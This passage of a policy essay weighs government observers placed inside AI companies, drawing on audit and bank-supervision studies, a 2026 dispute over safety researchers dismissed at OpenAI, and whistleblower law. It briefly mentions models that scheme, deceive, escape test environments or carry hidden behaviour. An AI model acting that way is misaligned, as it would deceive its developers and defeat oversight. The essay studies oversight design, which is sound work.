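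The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid more accurate auditors more.

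Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report such a reading. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Their beliefs and skills were the same under both, so incentives must explain much of the difference. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. The experiment also has little bearing on social ties, because an auditor who spends three days a year at a plant is unlikely to become close to its managers.

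### Two agencies rating the same bank

Government examiners do not need the firm's next contract, but they can still be lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied American banks with state charters, which have both a state and a federal supervisor. From the mid-1990s, the two supervisors took turns examining the smaller, healthier banks every 12 or 18 months. A timetable decided whose turn it was, so the study could compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank.

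Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in bank ratings, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state ratings was largest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to get into severe trouble later. This suggests that the state examiners were too soft, and not just that the federal ones were too harsh.

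The researchers then looked for causes by comparing states, which gives weaker evidence than comparing ratings of the same bank. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around 50%. State agencies seem to have been more lenient with banks when local jobs and lending were at risk. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were less lenient. This fits the information route, since a better-trained examiner depends less on the bank's explanations.

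Examiners' hopes of a job in finance did not explain the leniency, since those in the more lenient states were less likely to move into the industry, perhaps because they were less skilled. The state's level of corruption made no difference either.

### Careers between regulators and banks

*The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a large sample of publicly available CVs to trace when people moved between banks and their state and federal regulators. More regulators left for private firms during economic booms.

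Lucca and colleagues found that more people both joined and left banking regulators in periods of intense enforcement. If banks hired examiners as a reward for leniency, departures should have fallen in those periods. The researchers think the pattern fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for knowledge of the rules. Strict enforcement makes that knowledge more valuable, so an ambitious examiner might gain by being tough and thorough.

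This counts against the simplest story of the revolving door but does not rule out individual favours. The CVs show where people worked but not how they treated a particular bank. An examiner could be strict generally and still avoid offending the one firm she hopes to join. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), a summary by the same authors, also mentions a more favourable view of these moves, that the prospect of a private job later helps agencies attract skilled people.

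### What the safeguards can do

Regulators usually deal with friendships between observers and staff by rotating the observers. In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (Dudley, 2014), the New York Fed's president said its examiners move to another institution after three to five years. The NRC lets resident inspectors stay for up to seven. Rotation alone has a poor record, though. Gujarat already barred audit firms from checking the same plant more than three years in a row, at least on paper, and the readings were still false. A new observer who answers to the same manager, or depends on the same client, has the same reasons to be lenient as the last one.

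Rotation also loses knowledge. Suppose an observer needs six months to learn who does what at an AI company and where it keeps its records. The observer would spend a quarter of a two-year posting learning this, but only about 7% of a seven-year posting. With three-year postings, a team of six would have one member still learning on average. Replacing two people a year would let the others pass on what they know. The loss is probably smaller at an AI company than at a reactor, because much of what an observer learned three years ago will be out of date anyway. Observers also keep their general skills when they move. In the state agencies, the experience associated with tougher ratings was in examining banks generally rather than one particular bank.

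The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for taking both the payment and the choice of overseer away from the firm. Having the firm pay fees to an agency achieves much of this, unless the firm can switch agencies. Agarwal and colleagues recount that the mortgage lender Countrywide switched in 2007, after its regulators became more critical of its business. A law could keep the licensed verifiers whose incentives LawAI criticises, but have an agency assign them at random and pay them from a common fund.

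Repeating a random sample of the checks would be harder at an AI company than at a factory. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and paying them for agreement would encourage both to give the expected answer. Counts are easier to repeat, since a second team that recounts the unmonitored jobs should get the same number.

A second team works best if it has different interests from the first. The colleges that repeated the Gujarat readings could never audit those plants themselves, so they had no clients there to please. The bank study suggests that the stricter team should be present every time. When state and federal agencies stopped examining banks together and began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved and their capital fell slightly, compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Banks also began adjusting some figures in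 the six months before federal examiners were due, which is a reason to keep the second team's visits unpredictable.

Dudley described other ways to bring in second opinions. Examiners compare several banks at once and spend more time at New York Fed headquarters. A 16-member committee, with only three members from the New York Fed, oversees supervision of the largest firms. No single person has the final say, which protects against one captured official. But the committee also adds a layer of review, and Beim had found that such layers weakened findings. At Silicon Valley Bank, waiting for several offices to contribute helped delay action until the bank had failed.

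The case for long cooling-off periods is weaker than their popularity suggests. Beim wanted Congress to ban all regulators from working in the industry for three years after leaving government. At the time, the main federal rule for bank examiners covered only certain senior ones, for one year. According to PBS, Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed permanently barring regulators from working for institutions they had regulated. Neither study of examiners' careers supports the idea that departures to industry make regulators lenient. A long ban would also discourage skilled people from taking the job. A short ban covering only the company the observer had watched would discourage them much less, and it would deal with the favours that the CV study could not detect.

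None of these measures would have helped Segarra much, because her dispute was with her own managers, but a rule protecting dissent might have. Under such a rule, observers could file a signed finding before anyone edited it, and a manager who disagreed would have to overrule it in writing. An inspector general would get both documents, and the agency would publish them once secrecy was no longer needed. Segarra had offered to work in roughly this way. The studies do not test such a rule, and some of the findings it produced would be brave but others would be bad. The New York Fed's reforms were milder. Beim had suggested grading examiners on "willingness to contradict me", and Dudley reported that the bank now graded them on their willingness to share insights.

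### The dispute over AI evaluators' ties

AI companies are newer and harder to understand than banks, so observers would depend heavily on staff for explanations. The pay gap between observers and staff is also larger than at banks. Many evaluators already know the people they would be checking.

Evaluators' ties to AI companies became a political dispute in 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members see advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. The critics also pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul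 Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

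METR's reply about funding is a good answer to the problem that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, but it does not address friendships or shared beliefs, which can sway an observer without payment. Christiano's appointment to the board could have influenced the investigation only if someone already expected it at the time, and Curi does not report that anyone did. The defence that the field is small explains why such ties exist, but a small field is also a reason to disclose them and to keep people off cases that involve their relatives.

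The critics' two charges imply opposite errors. An evaluator too friendly with Anthropic would likely understate the danger of its models, while one convinced that AI threatens humanity would likely overstate it. METR's published work does not fit either charge neatly. METR has agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk from the company's models was low, but has publicly disagreed about whether they might have crossed a warning threshold.

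Shared beliefs could affect what evaluators look for more than what they conclude. If everyone at METR, Apollo Research and the companies' safety teams worries most about models that scheme, they may all neglect the same less dramatic problem. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models introduce security weaknesses into software. His company evaluates AI systems for clients, so he has an interest in saying this, but he may be right. A second team of security engineers or accident investigators would probably ask different questions.

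Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate faults and copy whatever they saw. Curi reports that some consider the idea unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

With few qualified evaluators, random assignment would also help less than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year. If five organisations were qualified and an agency drew one at random for OpenAI each year, it would draw the same one as the year before a fifth of the time. Excluding organisations with conflicts of interest would raise that share. The agency could enlarge the pool by training people from related fields, but these new evaluators would at first depend more on the company's explanations.

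Government employees would be free of some of these ties, but not of the pressure that seems to have made the state bank examiners go easier on banks when the local economy was weak. Federal officials who want American companies to stay ahead of China might play down a weakness in an American model for similar reasons, even if they had never met the people who built it. Moving observers between companies would not help, because they would still work for the same government. An inspector general or a technical team that answers to Congress would have less reason to protect the policy of keeping American companies ahead.

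## What embedding costs in security, candour and political trust

Even an observer the company has not captured can do harm. A spy may gain access to the model through the observer, staff may stop speaking freely, and officials may misuse what the observer learns. Some of these costs are serious, though AI companies have a reason to exaggerate them because they are also arguments for keeping observers out.

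### One more person near the weights

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. A foreign intelligence service can bribe, threaten or trick anyone who has access. Six observers would add only 2% to the number of people with access at a company where 300 employees already had it, but they would need unusually broad access, because they have to compare training records with safety tests and internal use, while most engineers see only their own part. Observers who rotate between companies would also take knowledge of one company's methods to its rivals.

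The agency's headquarters would also be a target, because it would hold findings about every developer. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records from background checks on 21.5 million people. Officials therefore cannot promise companies that their secrets will be safe with the government.

Company staff are a risk as well. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. This is only an allegation, but it shows why a company might distrust its own employees, let alone government observers.

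Security clearances are the usual first defence. Applicants list their foreign contacts and debts, and investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicants. This screens out some, but not all, of the people who would be easy to blackmail or bribe. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, kept his clearance and passed two lie detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

Clearances also give the executive branch control over who can observe. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that an employment appeals board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. An administration that disliked an observer's findings could withdraw the clearance and end the posting without disputing them. If the company did the vetting, it would have the same power over its critics. A law could list the permitted grounds for rejecting an observer and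 allow appeals to a panel that neither the company nor the White House controls.

The second defence is to make observers work at terminals on the premises, with no internet connection and no way to attach a storage device. The company normally owns these machines and logs what people open on them. If an observer searches for messages about a skipped test, managers could see the search and have an explanation ready by the next day. It would be better for the agency to hold the log and release parts of it to the company only when there is specific evidence of a leak.

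Limits on copying protect weights much better than they protect ideas. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a terminal let an observer send out 50 megabytes of notes a day, sending out the whole model would take about 55 years. But an observer could memorise a new training method that fits on one page, and no terminal can prevent that. For such secrets, companies have to rely on criminal penalties and on keeping observers away from methods they do not need to see.

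An observer who cannot copy anything cannot keep evidence. If the company later deletes a transcript, the agency has only the observer's word for what was in it. A cryptographic hash would solve most of this problem. It is a short number that a program computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file almost certainly produces a different number. The observer could take away the hash, which would reveal nothing useful to a thief, and the law would require the company to keep the file. In a dispute, anyone with both could check whether the company had altered the file.

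### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees might say less with an official present, especially in writing, but they might say more if they had someone safe to tell. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much this depends on the rules for talking to outsiders, though the outsiders in that case were private parties.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

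The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The table lists the reasons they say they heard and their answers.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
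|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | Co-led the safety cases programme | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
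| Balesni | Cross-company commitments to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

The company answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It added that its work required a high degree of trust.

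According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they deny being the source of a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

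The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting unreleased designs, and it may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file. But it has not said which rule each person broke, and Korbak says it gave him a reason only verbally.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. The company denies this, and the claim goes further than the evidence. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Two of the three people dismissed had worked closely with outside safety groups, and colleagues who do similar work cannot tell what is allowed. The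 dismissed researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but they have a grievance against the company, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. OpenAI kept METR on, though with less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI also has a list of staff Apollo Research may talk to without involving the company. People on the list have some protection because they know they have permission, but a frank conversation now carries more risk for everyone else.

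If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI left an employee with access to an executive's email after she had asked for that access to be removed. An observer's access should expire automatically unless someone renews it, so that nobody has to wonder later why the observer could open a file.

### Someone safe to tell

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers, citing The New York Times, added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Congress. If the two employees could have spoken safely to an observer, the observer might have passed their warning to a government agency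 before the attack.

Going over managers' heads inside the company can also be risky. In an interview summarised by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said he sent the board a memo about the danger of Chinese espionage after a major security incident. He said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it, and OpenAI later dismissed him. This is only his account, but it suggests why some employees would prefer to raise concerns with someone the company does not employ.

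American law does not yet make it safe for employees of AI companies to tell the government about the risks they see. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal protection for private employees generally covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Many AI risks involve no illegal conduct, so an engineer who told the government that a model could escape its test environment might have no protection.

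California's AI law, SB 53, covers some safety warnings, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who spots an early problem can seldom show that it could cause that much harm. Late amendments also reduced the number of people the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

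Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same terms, extended to cover contractors. Both versions would stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

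Neither proposal would necessarily have helped Korbak. A law that protects reports to the government may not cover a conversation with METR, so an employee could be safer making the same remark to a state observer than to a private evaluator. Congress could fix this by naming embedded evaluators as people employees may speak to.

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Under a useful rule in the nuclear industry, employees first have to show that raising a safety concern contributed to their punishment. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Under that standard, an AI company would have to produce its evidence, and an employee who really had leaked secrets would still lose.

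Even with legal protection, employees would be uncomfortable admitting their own mistakes to an official who can penalise the company. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, not the regulator, collect confidential reports from pilots and remove their names. Pilots who report an honest mistake can often avoid a penalty. An observer in an AI company could similarly hear employees in private and keep their names out of reports. This protection would be weak in a small team, because managers could often guess who had spoken. The observer would need to find the same fact in the company's records before reporting it.

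### Whom the observer serves

Employees might trust the observer but not the observer's government. An American programme would probably start at CAISI, whose recent history gives employees some reason for that distrust.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre, then gave the job to Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall left after about three months (The Next Web, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

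The White House then became more involved in the centre's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

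On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. In the version ABC News carried, critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

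Both views are plausible. An agency the White House ignores cannot stop a dangerous model, and an elected president has a legitimate interest in what the agency finds. An informal reporting line is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But while the centre's reports are paused, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did.

An observer inside a company could serve the executive branch in more ways than a tester who receives finished models. The observer might see which employees criticise the president, how the company plans to answer a lawsuit, or what its lobbyists are telling Congress. The administration also favours some companies over others. In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), a source said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been public about his disdain for Anthropic. An official with an observer's notes could leak an embarrassing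 document or delay a release at a company the administration dislikes, and ignore the same problem at a rival it favours.

Dillingham and colleagues worry that the executive has no motive to look for AI models loyal to itself, and this concern is stronger when the executive also has leverage over the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues argue that officials might not have to ask for a biased model, because a company could produce one in the hope of faster approval or a better contract. They give no example of this happening.

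### Secret rules

In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the government has also kept much of its testing process for frontier models confidential. The process supports the executive order of 2 June.

In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Another 27 organisations signed, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but they wanted to see the standards and how the process works. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers.

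The signatories are right to separate the rules from the findings. Bank ratings are confidential, but anyone can read the handbook that sets out what examiners are supposed to check. If the rules are secret too, Congress cannot tell whether officials are applying them equally, and a company that gets worse treatment than its rival may not know it. The Commerce Department's centre has already renegotiated its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A programme of embedded observers should have a published mandate before the first observer arrives.

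### Four checks on the executive

Congress could put observers under a commission with members from both parties, so that no single official could direct them. The NRC has this form, with five commissioners who serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025. A commission makes interference slower and more visible but doesn't rule it out. It can also be slow to act, which would matter if a model were doing something dangerous and observers needed a decision the same day.

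Reports to Congress would be easier to arrange. Lawmakers had to ask in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing, and the 20 Democrats who wrote to OpenAI could not compel it to answer. A law could require observers to send their reports simultaneously to the agency and to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees. The president's allies in Congress might ignore a bad report, but the White House could not keep it from the opposition. The drawback is that there would be more copies of sensitive documents and more people who could leak them.

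Courts are better at blocking a formal order than at stopping quiet pressure. Dillingham and colleagues cite a federal appeals court ruling that the Biden administration had unconstitutionally pressed social media platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without deciding whether the pressure was legal, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. An AI company would establish standing more easily, but it might not want to sue a government that approves its chip exports and buys its models.

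Joint teams of officials and private evaluators look more promising. They would combine the official's legal right of access with the evaluator's experience and right to publish. Both would see the same evidence and could file separate conclusions. If the White House suppressed the official's report, the evaluator could announce that a serious finding existed without revealing any trade secrets. The arrangement would not depend on the official being completely independent.

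The arrangement would fail if the executive could choose the evaluators or revoke their clearances at will. Some White House officials already distrust the existing evaluation groups. Congress would need to have someone else, perhaps the commission, choose the evaluators, and require reports to both parties in case the evaluators stayed quiet. Together these measures would protect against misuse much better than any one alone, but they would also delay the programme's start.

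Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress. It could be part of an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Independent researchers could start testing sooner, because many officials use the same commercial models as the public. Their tests would be weaker than an inside audit, since they would usually have no access to the weights or training data.

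### Unearned credit

An observer's presence can make a company look safer than it is. An official's badge at OpenAI would show only that the official was there, whereas the mark on inspected meat shows that the meat passed. A company could still mention the official whenever someone asked about safety, much as JPMorgan cited its regulators to reassure investors.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) raises a similar objection to government testing, arguing that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight. It also cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would make people more confident. If that is right, companies have a commercial reason to welcome observers, especially weak ones.

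Weak observers may still be worth having, because they can preserve evidence and learn how the company works before Congress gives them more authority. But the public and Congress may treat the problem as solved. A law could forbid companies to cite an observer's presence as evidence that a model is safe. The agency could also publish a short account every six months of which systems its observers examined, which requests companies refused and which recommendations remained open. The account would not reveal how a model works, but readers could see when an observer had spent the whole period on two systems out of fifty.

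### Foreign customers

A German or Indian buyer may see an American official inside an AI company as a channel to the American government. Americans have made much the same argument about ByteDance, whose main Chinese subsidiary has a state-appointed director.

India banned TikTok in 2020. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Later that year Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for sending European users' data to China without showing that it would be properly protected there. These decisions do not show how much the state director mattered. The court and the regulator were chiefly concerned with data and with what Chinese law lets the authorities demand. ByteDance would probably have faced most of this distrust even without a state director on its board.

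Foreign governments and courts have also reacted to American access to company data. In 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected through technology companies, Germany decided to drop the American company Verizon as a supplier of government networks. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. Both objections were to what the American government could do with data, not to officials working inside companies. American technology companies kept most of their European business, but some had to change where they stored data and what they promised customers.

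Safety observers would therefore alarm foreign customers most if they could read customers' conversations or answered to an intelligence agency. The second possibility is realistic, because in May the administration was considering having the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence help oversee model reviews, according to a New York Times report that Hatheway cites. In October the president made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar, according to Reuters. A foreign ministry that uses an American model for its drafts should ask who reads the observer's reports.

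The buyer's alternatives have also improved. Anyone can download the weights of several Chinese models and run them on their own computers, which keeps the conversations away from both governments. The buyer would still have to worry about hidden behaviour that a developer or a state had trained into the model.

A narrow legal mandate would address part of the objection. It could bar observers from seeing customer data except when investigating a specific incident, and from asking the company to change a model's political views or collect information for the government. Foreign buyers would still have to trust the US government to obey that law. They would have better evidence of compliance if staff from an allied institute, such as Britain's AISI, worked alongside the American observers and could tell their own government when the Americans broke the rules.
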